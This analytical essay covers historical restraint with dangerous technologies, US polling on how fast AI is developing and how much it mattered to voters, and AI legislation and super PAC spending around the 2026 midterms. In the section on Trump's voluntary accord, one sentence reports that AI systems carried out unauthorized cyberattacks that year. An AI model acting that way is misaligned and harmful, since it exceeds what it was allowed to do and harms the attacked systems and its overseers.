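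The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab barely restricted researchers at first, because they could not keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two teams kept embryos growing for about 13 days and then stopped. Five years later the International Society for Stem Cell Research stopped prohibiting longer experiments and suggested that countries consider allowing them case by case, if the public approved. The society's guidelines do not override national laws, and Britain's limit remained law. But scientists' support for the rule weakened soon after it began to restrict their work. AI companies may also find it easy to keep promises not to build certain capabilities until they are able to build them.

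The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm against heritable gene editing, which changes DNA that children will pass on. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, in the hope of protecting them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The episode probably strengthened the norm for a while, but it also showed that one scientist with modest resources could break it in secret.

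By 2025 American companies were openly pursuing embryo editing. Preventive, a San Francisco start-up whose backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe enough to prevent inherited disease. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics, had similar aims. Congress still bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Preventive said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless research showed that the method was safe.

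Better editing tools and new investors preceded this change. Seven years had passed since the scandal, so fading memory may also have contributed, but that is hard to test. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, and Korzekwa suspects that such incidents shape opinion for decades. Memory of a scandal seems to last longer when it has led to an institution, such as review boards in the United States, while investors in a new industry have more reason to disregard it.

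### Counting what nobody built

The cases above are famous, which makes them a poor sample. Dangerous technologies that people declined to build are easy to overlook because they may leave only a memo in an archive. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that we therefore underestimate how often people have held back. Few people remember, for instance, that the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programs that countries started or considered also ended without a weapon.

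Maas adds that people misread the cases they do know about, tending to assume that a technology a government abandoned because of its risks would never have worked. Elsewhere, Maas says his list of delayed and abandoned technologies has reached about 160 candidates, many of which still need a lot of investigation.

A long list of such cases can also exaggerate how much restraint people have shown, since giving up a useless or unaffordable technology takes little. The list includes electric cars, which lost ground to petrol cars in the early twentieth century. Maas attributes this partly to the belief that petrol engines were more masculine, but weak batteries are a simpler explanation. Governments dropped nuclear-powered aircraft because of their cost as well as their danger.

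Maas and AI Impacts both searched for cases of restraint, so their lists show that it happens but not how often, or whether a case like geoengineering is typical. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists more than ten other plausible cases, including human genetic engineering and fracking, that its researchers have not investigated. To estimate a rate, someone would have to list the technologies that experts at some past date considered both valuable and dangerous, then trace what happened to each one.

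None of the cases can refute Bostrom's conjecture either, because all of these technologies could still spread. But the cases do show that delays of decades are possible.

### How closely the cases resemble AI

Norms should work best when the reward for breaking them is small, breaches are easy to see and few people have to cooperate. Few of the cases meet all three conditions, and frontier AI meets only some. The ratings below are rough.

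| Technology | Reward to whoever goes ahead | Visibility of a breach | Who has to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Modest, since the whole world shares the benefit | High at full scale, low for small releases | Large countries, and increasingly companies |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Very high | Each country decides for itself |
| Covid challenge trials | Billions of dollars in profit | High | A few drug companies |
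| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Scientific prestige | Low | A small number of laboratories |
| Modified crops | Large for seed companies | Fairly high, because tests can detect the genes | Each country decides for itself |
| Nuclear testing | Military knowledge | High, except for small hidden tests | Nine nuclear-armed states |
| Landmines | Large for a country expecting invasion | Low until someone finds the mines | Most of the world's armies |
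| Heritable gene editing | Prestige, and perhaps large profits later | Low until a birth | Many scientists and clinics |
| Frontier AI | Very large, and mostly private | High for data centers, low for what runs in them | A few companies and governments |

The most worrying difference between AI and earlier technologies is the financial reward for developers. Microsoft, Google and other companies expect to keep a large share of what AI earns, whereas much of the value of geoengineering or an earlier vaccine would have gone to people other than the developers. Maas notes that past governments found it easier to abandon projects with a long, uncertain path to completion and no profitable product before the end. AI developers, by contrast, can use the revenue from each new model to help fund the next.

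AI is also a much older field than geoengineering was when its taboo held. A few climate scientists could keep the subject out of journals when almost nobody worked on it. Thousands of people have built careers in AI, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo on a topic could take hold among them now. But scientific communities cross borders more easily than national laws do, so if leading researchers turned against some kind of AI, their views might spread further than Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops did.

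A nuclear plant is easy to identify early in its construction, while a data center that trains a new model looks much like one that updates a search engine. Hatz finds that scholars often cite this difference as a reason nuclear agreements are a poor guide to AI. They also point out that private companies do much of the work on AI and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. According to one of the studies she reviews, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in doing so. The United States and China do not yet share a view of AI that would give them the same reason to cooperate.

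Relatively few actors develop frontier AI today, so in that respect it looks more like nuclear testing than gene editing, though that could change as training gets cheaper.

Even a norm as strong as the one against nuclear power might not be enough for AI. The harm from most older technologies grew with the amount that people built. Someone who fears nuclear waste can reasonably think that ten plants are about ten times as bad as one, so halving the number would halve the harm. But Korzekwa warns that a single very powerful AI system could endanger the whole world.

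## What the public wants, and how much it weighs with voters

In a September 2026 survey of US adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said its speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

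Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted between September 16 and 18. Most also thought that the United States needs to develop AI to stay competitive and must do so faster than China.

Like Bicchieri's conditional cooperator, a person who wants both might oppose a pause that bound only American companies. Questions about pace alone would still count that person as a supporter of slowing down, so they may overstate support for the United States slowing down by itself.

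### How wording changes the answer

Some surveys asked almost the same question as AP-NORC, including Pew Research Center's (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov's for the Economist (reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Other surveys offered different choices. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful and rapid development. In 2025 Gallup asked whether safety rules were worth a delay. It ran that survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants America to stay ahead of China in technology.

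Two of the polls in the table come from groups that campaign on AI. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, commissioned a poll from YouGov in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran shortly before the institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence.

| Commissioned by | When | Respondents | Choices | Result |
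|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP and NORC | September 2026 | US adults | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| The Economist | May 2026 | Americans | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | US adults | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful, to manage risks; rapid, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80%, about 20% |
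| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Several policies on superhuman AI | 64% for waiting until it is proven safe, or never building it |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | April–May 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly; develop as fast as possible | 80%, 9% |
| AI Policy Institute | July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow down, speed up | 72%, 8% |

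When Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% of respondents chose it. The share who said "too quickly" was almost the same as in the AP-NORC survey, while the shares for "about right" and "too slowly" were smaller. This suggests that undecided people, when pressed, mostly say the pace is about right or too slow, though opinion may also have shifted in the seven months between the surveys. Either way, the majority who said "too quickly" doesn't seem to depend on pushing people with no opinion into giving one.

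The 80% support for careful development in the Fox News poll isn't comparable with the earlier figure, so it doesn't show stronger support for slowing down. Each answer in the poll combined a speed with a reason for it, and none fit voters who were happy with the current speed. "Careful" is also an easy word to agree with. A company could call its approach careful if it tested its models thoroughly and still released them every few months.

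Only about a fifth of voters in the Fox News poll preferred rapid development when the question gave competition with China as the reason for it, although many politicians treat that competition as a decisive argument against slowing down. When AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for government policy separately, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Yet most people in the CBS News survey wanted to develop AI faster than China. Competing with China is much less popular when people have to choose between it and safety than when it appears to involve no trade-off.

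Hope for medical progress may have a similar effect. Most people in the CBS News survey thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and CBS News gives this as one reason so few wanted to stop it. That explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't test it. One way to test it would be to remind a random half of respondents about possible cures before asking everyone about the pace of AI development.

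Who sponsored the polls matters less here than one might expect. The Special Competitive Studies Project worries about falling behind China, yet its poll found that 80% would keep safety rules even if that slowed AI down. The Future of Life Institute's 64% result suits its campaign better, but it concerns superhuman AI, which many people would treat more cautiously than the AI they use at work. The 64% also includes both people who never want anyone to build such a system and people who would accept one after proof of safety, and they may expect that proof next year or think it is impossible.

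None of these questions includes a specific policy that would slow frontier AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs. They also include few of the possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research, lower returns on pension funds or a stronger China. Support for a specific proposal could be lower than 64% after opponents pointed out its drawbacks.

### Which risks worry people

Wanting slower AI does not always mean fearing catastrophe. In October 2026, Ipsos asked Americans about a list of possible harms for ABC News and the Washington Post. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives the shares who saw a high risk of each:

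| Possible harm | Saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| The loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People becoming unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24% of Republicans. These figures don't show much about how likely people think extinction is, because respondents had to decide for themselves what "high" meant. Many people would consider a 5% chance of extinction high, though they might not think the same of a 5% chance of losing a job.

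People were more negative about AI's effect on society than about its effect on them personally. In the same survey, 57% said AI was bad for society, while 49% said it was bad for them and 50% said it was good for them. Far more people called AI extremely bad for society (17%) than extremely good (2%). This could matter politically, because people with strong feelings are more likely to write to a representative or attend a meeting.

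Using AI doesn't seem to make people like it. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI every month. In the Ipsos survey, young people were also more likely than older people to call AI bad for society, and AP-NORC found them more concerned about its speed. Barnett fears that society will come to depend on AI and then resist any limit on it, but so far the age group that uses AI most is among the most worried. These surveys compare age groups, though, so the young people who use AI most may not be the ones who worry about it.

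### Whom people trust to manage it

Distrust of AI companies is widespread. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies wanted AI to replace human workers, and the same share said the companies wanted more power for themselves. Most people also credited them with better motives, such as advancing science and medicine (71%). By September, people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly on their own, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

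Voters agree much less about who should restrict AI. When Fox News asked them to choose one regulator, 28% chose the technology industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The industry's narrow lead is misleading, because about 61% chose some part of government but were split among three options.

Neither political party has gained much from the public's unease. About four in ten people told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. Two thirds of Americans disapproved of President Trump's performance on AI.

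### Whether opinion has changed

Pollsters can reliably tell whether people have changed their minds only by repeating a question in the same words. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release. It rose to 52% in August 2023 and then barely changed, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

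In Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, and stayed there in 2025. More than half said AI does about as much harm as good.

Attitudes later hardened again. Quinnipiac University asked people in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, to 55%, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). This doesn't contradict Gallup's figures, which cover an earlier period and a different question.

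Feeling better informed about AI does not explain why people turned against it. In Quinnipiac University's (2026) trend tables, 47% said in April 2025 that they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and 45% said so in March 2026. Respondents may have been reacting to news or to changes at work, or they may have picked up the views of the people around them.

The Fox News poll of December 2025 found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. Fox News (2026) warns, however, that its surveys before January 2024 were by telephone only, and that it may word questions slightly differently for people who answer online. In the December survey about a quarter of respondents answered online. For that change alone to explain the rise, the online respondents would have to have been about 27 points more worried than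 those on the telephone:

$$\frac{7}{0.255} \approx 27$$

A gap that large is unlikely, so some of the rise was probably real.

These questions measure concern about AI in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think about its pace. The AI Policy Institute asked people what they wanted, while AP-NORC asked them to judge the current speed, so the difference between 72% in 2023 and 64% in 2026 does not show that support for slowing down has fallen. A majority appears to have been uneasy about the speed of AI since at least 2023, long before the subject became prominent in elections.

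### Three measures of salience

In the New York Times/Siena poll of September 8–13, 2026, less than 1% of likely voters named AI or data centers as the issue that mattered most to their vote for Congress. In El País' *La influencia de la IA en las elecciones de Estados Unidos*, Nate Cohn, who analyzes polls for the Times, puts the number at 11 of more than 1,500 people. In October, voters in a Gallup survey ranked AI and data centers tenth out of 11 issues. But after the November 3 midterms, 55% of Ohio voters said AI and data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites all three results and concludes that AI was on many voters' minds in the midterms but was not a defining issue.

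The three questions measured different things. The Times/Siena question allowed only one answer, so people would choose AI only if it mattered more to them than the economy, immigration and every other issue. Cohn calls this a demanding test, and few issues pass it. When Pew let people name their main concern in their own words, economic issues came first and government ethics came second with only 9%, according to Vanguard's *US midterms* (2026).

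Cohn compares AI with education and gun policy, which are also very rarely the top issue. But many voters still consider these issues very important when they can rate each one separately. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 62% of voters called education very important to their vote, 45% said the same of guns, and 44% said the same of AI, which ranked eleventh out of 16 issues.

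Gallup also had people rate each issue, so an issue could rank low and still matter to many voters. UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections* reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important and about 40% said the same of immigration. Climate change came last with 29%. AI and data centers ranked just above it, so between about 29% and 40% of voters must have called them extremely important.

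The Ohio question made it easiest for an issue to count as important, because voters could call any number of things a major factor and the 55% combines "crucial" and "major" answers. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that nationally, 23% of voters in the NBC exit poll chose "crucial" and another 33% chose "major".

All three results could therefore come from the same 100 people, without any of them being confused or dishonest. One would put AI above every other issue, about 35, including that person, would call it extremely important, and 55 would say it was at least a major factor in their vote.

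The real surveys also differed in date and place. In Ohio, the Democratic candidate for the Senate had attacked his opponent for months over data centers, so voters there had heard more about the subject than most Americans. Cohn notes that AI safety became a prominent political issue in the ten days after the Times finished writing its questions. The Times/Siena poll did not ask about safety, according to Infobae's *¿Qué tan popular es la IA entre los votantes?* (2026). The share of voters who put AI first had been just as small in the spring. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts said it should be Congress's top priority.

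### What the exit poll can and can't show

After the election, NBC and CBS both reported that data centers had been a major factor for more than half of voters. Both networks used the same survey, so their reports are not independent findings. Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll* explains that the research firm SSRS conducts the survey for the Associated Press and six television networks, interviewing about 75,000 voters before or on Election Day and roughly 25,000 more at polling places. The large sample keeps random error small, but it can't correct for people who misjudge the reasons for their own votes.

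People often misjudge the reasons for their votes. Someone who has always voted for Democrats may honestly say that data centers were a major factor because the candidate talked about them, but would have voted the same way if the candidate hadn't. The political scientist Barbara Trish writes in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (2026) that about two thirds of the voters who called data centers a major or crucial factor were Democrats. Most of those Democrats were probably going to vote for a Democrat anyway.

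Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centers were more likely to support Democratic candidates, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is better evidence than the exit poll, but it doesn't rule out that voters who had already chosen a Democrat might have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

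An issue can matter in an election even if it changes only a few votes. Suppose that one in twenty of the 56% of voters who called data centers a major or crucial factor switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of them. Those voters would be 2.8% of the electorate. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by 5.6 percentage points, which is enough to decide many close races. If one in a hundred switched, the gap would change by about 1.1 points. We can't tell from the exit poll which of these is closer to the truth.

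It also leaves unclear what voters were thinking about. Some reports say the question was about AI and data centers, while others mention only data centers. A voter angry about electricity bills could answer "crucial" without having a view on how fast companies should train new models.

### The figure a politician should heed

A politician choosing a main campaign theme should pay most attention to the figure of under 1%. Hardly anyone will choose a candidate because of AI alone, and campaigning on it takes time away from prices. The AP-NORC survey in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* also supports putting prices first. About eight in ten registered voters wanted lower living costs to be a high priority for the next Congress, while about four in ten said the same of new laws on AI.

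A politician deciding which side to take on AI needs to know how many votes each position would win or lose. The under-1% figure is too low for this purpose, because voters can reject a candidate over their third or fourth concern. The exit poll's figure is too high, because it includes people who would have voted the same way anyway. The exit poll is still a serious warning for a candidate who has welcomed data centers, especially since many Republicans dislike them too, but it is weak evidence that voters would reward a candidate for supporting limits on frontier training.

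An experiment could measure more directly how much AI matters to voters. Researchers would show voters pairs of imaginary candidates whose party and views on jobs, taxes and AI varied at random, and ask which they preferred. The effect of a candidate's AI position on their choices would be a better guide than voters' own explanations of their votes.

Voters are also unusually unsure which party to trust on AI. In the Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, so 82% had a preference, compared with 97% on immigration. Cohn takes this as a sign that voters have not yet made up their minds about AI, or don't know where the parties stand. The parties' supporters already differ in how much they care about AI. In Pew's survey, 54% of people who backed Democratic candidates called it very important to their vote, as did 34% of those who backed Republicans.

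That gap is still much smaller than the one on climate policy, which 66% of Democratic supporters and 15% of Republican supporters called very important. If AI became as partisan as climate change, the issue would influence more Democratic politicians. But many Republicans who now think AI is moving too fast might change their minds out of party loyalty, and a slowdown would then depend on which party held power.

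What politicians believe about voters can matter as much as what voters think. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' three most important issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). The staff were right that other issues would come first, but seven months later more than half of voters called data centers a major factor. A member of Congress who relied only on the staff's judgment might not have expected that.

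### Other countries

Americans are among the people most worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in the spring of 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about it, as did half of Italians. The figure was 16% in South Korea, and the median across all 25 countries was 34%. South Koreans have as much experience of advanced technology as Americans do, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference.

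Support for regulation is also high in Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% two years earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean that people want slower development, since some might be happy with rapid progress under strict rules.

Pew's survey did not include China, where other polls have found much more enthusiasm for AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. This may mean that the Chinese government faces little public pressure to slow AI development, but the question was about products, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot while worrying about what companies will build next.

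The Chinese sample was also unusual. Ipsos conducts the survey online and cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated or affluent than the population as a whole. These respondents are probably more likely than farmers or factory workers to benefit from AI.

Chinese respondents may also hide their doubts about AI, as people hid their views in Kuran's account of revolutions. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested whether people do this when asked about the Communist Party. More than 90% expressed support when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% when people reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with, not which ones. Complaining about AI is less dangerous than criticizing the party, so the distortion is probably smaller. But the government promotes AI as a national project, and some people may not want to tell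 a stranger that they dislike it.

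## Whether governments act on public opinion about AI

The majority who want slower AI can get it through the law only if elected officials act on public opinion. In 2003 the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed research on whether governments do what voters want. He found that public opinion affected policy in about three quarters of the tests, and had more effect on issues people cared about. Other scholars think much of this apparent influence comes from business and the rich, who often want the same things as everyone else.

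### Quiet issues and loud ones

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explains when business gets its way by studying the rules for corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters had opinions about takeovers, so politicians gained nothing by learning the subject. They deferred to corporate managers, who understood it, lobbied hard and usually got the rules they wanted.

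Managers lose much of this advantage when an issue becomes salient. Journalists start to look for critics of the industry, and a politician can win votes by opposing it, so expertise and private meetings count for less. Culpepper found that managers had more trouble over executive pay, which angered voters far more than takeover rules did. He claims that parties and voters have a say in the result when an issue is salient, but not that business always loses.

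The best-known argument that ordinary Americans have little influence is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated how many people with average incomes and how many at the 90th percentile of income supported each change, and which side the powerful interest groups took. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, they found

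$$\text{chance of adoption} = \text{constant} + 0.03\,C + 0.76\,E + 0.56\,G$$

Here *C* is support among average citizens, *E* is support among the affluent, and *G* is support among interest groups. A change from the lowest to the highest support among the affluent raised the chance of adoption by 76 percentage points. The same change among average citizens raised it by 3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

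Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually agree, which makes it hard to tell whose support mattered. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups took the same side on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. So the middle class often gets what it wants even when the rich disagree, though interest groups may have brought about some of those outcomes.

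Gilens and Page also found that even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. American lawmaking gives a determined minority many chances to stop a bill. In 2025, about 80% of Americans told Gallup that they would keep AI safety rules even if development slowed. If AI were a typical issue, they would have a slightly less than even chance of getting such rules. AI is not quite typical, because the industry is divided. Some of its richest people want stricter rules and have spent heavily to get them, so a new AI law would not prove that public opinion had prevailed over business interests.

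### A veto, a vote and a voluntary accord

California came close to restricting frontier AI in 2024, before most voters had thought about the subject. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

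In three polls by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute, between 59% and 70% of Californians supported SB 1047, a state AI safety bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found only 28% in favor when it warned respondents of large fines for small start-ups. Both houses of the legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models when cheaper ones might be just as dangerous. OpenAI, Google and Meta had lobbied against it, while Anthropic thought it would probably do more good than harm.

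Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is what Culpepper would expect on an issue that gets little public attention, since few Californians were likely to vote against Newsom over a technical bill. The bill could have slowed deployment by requiring developers to hold back dangerous models. It would probably have had little effect on training.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a House Republican proposal to block most state and local AI laws for ten years, a heavy defeat for the AI industry. Anusha Mathur writes in NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* that so many people had condemned the proposal that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice. But governors and state attorneys general from both parties also wanted to protect their own powers. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the proposal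 abandoned it once it was sure to lose. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote didn't slow AI development, but it left states free to pass laws intended to slow it.

The states have mostly used that freedom to require disclosure. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model. A company can be fined for breaking its published plan, so the law could delay a release if the company had committed to holding such a model back, but the company writes the plan and can revise it.

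New York's RAISE Act lost its main restriction before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to make it more like California's AI law, which meant dropping the prohibition.

Colorado retreated further in 2026. It had passed a broad law in 2024 on AI systems that make important decisions about people, and then faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's complaint that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The original law dealt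 with how organizations use AI, so neither version would have slowed frontier training much.

The Justice Department joined the Colorado case as part of a wider federal effort to curb state AI laws without Congress, after the Senate had refused to do so. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Both Republicans and Democrats objected. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Republican leaders promised to act on the request, in a statement published by the House Judiciary Committee, but Congress has not passed such a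 standard.

By September 2026 AI had become a prominent issue, but Congress was still doing very little about it. That month, the only thing Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). A bill on that subject failed.

Trump chose a voluntary accord instead, which he signed at the White House that September with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation. The accord does not cap training or delay any model. An auditor's warning might persuade a company to wait, but the company could ignore it.

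Voters may have pushed Trump toward the accord, which came five weeks before the midterms, but he had other reasons to act. AI systems had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks that year, and several of the executives had said that governments should supervise AI development.

Between 2024 and 2026, the AI industry lost when it needed Congress to pass a new law, but did much better when its opponents needed one. Opponents of the ten-year block on state AI laws only had to defeat one proposal. Supporters of SB 1047 had to win over both houses of the California legislature and the governor, and the laws that later passed had lost the provisions most likely to hold back a model. The growing salience of AI as a public issue helped those laws pass, but it had not yet produced a binding limit on frontier development.

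### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Stan (2026) describes both in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

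Public First says it spent more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. A tracker that Stan cites counts $79 million from AI super PACs, but it covers only races for Congress, so it leaves out spending such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future put into the race for governor of Florida.

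The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks had spent $21.3 million on his race, about 42% of their $50.7 million in primary spending.

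Bores's defeat could discourage other legislators from writing AI laws. But the network that supported him spent almost twice as much as the one that opposed him, so money alone can't explain the result. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one author of AI regulation out of Congress but didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation.

The network also lost support because of the victory. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* dates his decision to September. In mid-October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again. Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Altman said the same month that AI money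 in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future's largest late bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Two committees linked to the group spent $4.8 million supporting her, but she lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

Overall, 41 of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future backed were elected (85%), compared with 10 of 17 for Public First (59%). These rates are weak evidence of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future gave mostly to candidates who were going to win anyway. That may be a sensible strategy for a donor who wants to stop a law, since keeping on good terms with a safe incumbent costs less than rescuing a weak one, and blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing it.

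Even so, some candidates the network supported have since taken positions its donors dislike. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. In Florida, Governor-elect Byron Donalds supported state AI regulations that the donors oppose. Jimmy Panetta of California stayed closer to the network's position and stressed innovation and competitiveness.

Public First helped elect Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's original AI law. Wiener promises independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, another winner the group supported, promised to seek transparency, accountability and technical standards. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that a smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, spent over $1 million against Representative Jimmy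 Gomez of California, who lost.

A few winners want to go much further. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, proposes banning superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable ones. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in the same state, centered his campaign on opposing local data centers and called for a pause in AI development. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas also won after campaigning against data centers. Promising to make data centers pay for their electricity does not commit a politician to limiting AI training.

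### Whether support for AI cost Republicans their seats

The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI "boosters". Its scorecard rates members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on their votes and public statements. The article presents the finding as a defeat for the AI industry.

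The figure means little without the share of all House Republicans who were boosters, which Newsweek doesn't give. If that share was also 87%, boosters lost no more often than other House Republicans. NOTUS offers a rough substitute. Mathur found enough material to classify 118 Republicans in the House and Senate, and nearly 70% of them seemed generally positive about AI.

If 70% of House Republicans were boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, we would expect 10 or 11 boosters among 15 losers. The chance of 13 or more would be

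$$\sum_{k=13}^{15}\binom{15}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{15-k}\approx 0.13$$

or about one in eight. If the true share were 80%, the chance would rise to about 40%. If it were 60%, the chance would be under 3%, and Newsweek's result would be much more striking. So everything depends on a number that we know only roughly. Mathur calls her method subjective, and she and Newsweek sorted members by different standards. The Republicans she couldn't classify may also have been less enthusiastic than those who had spoken up.

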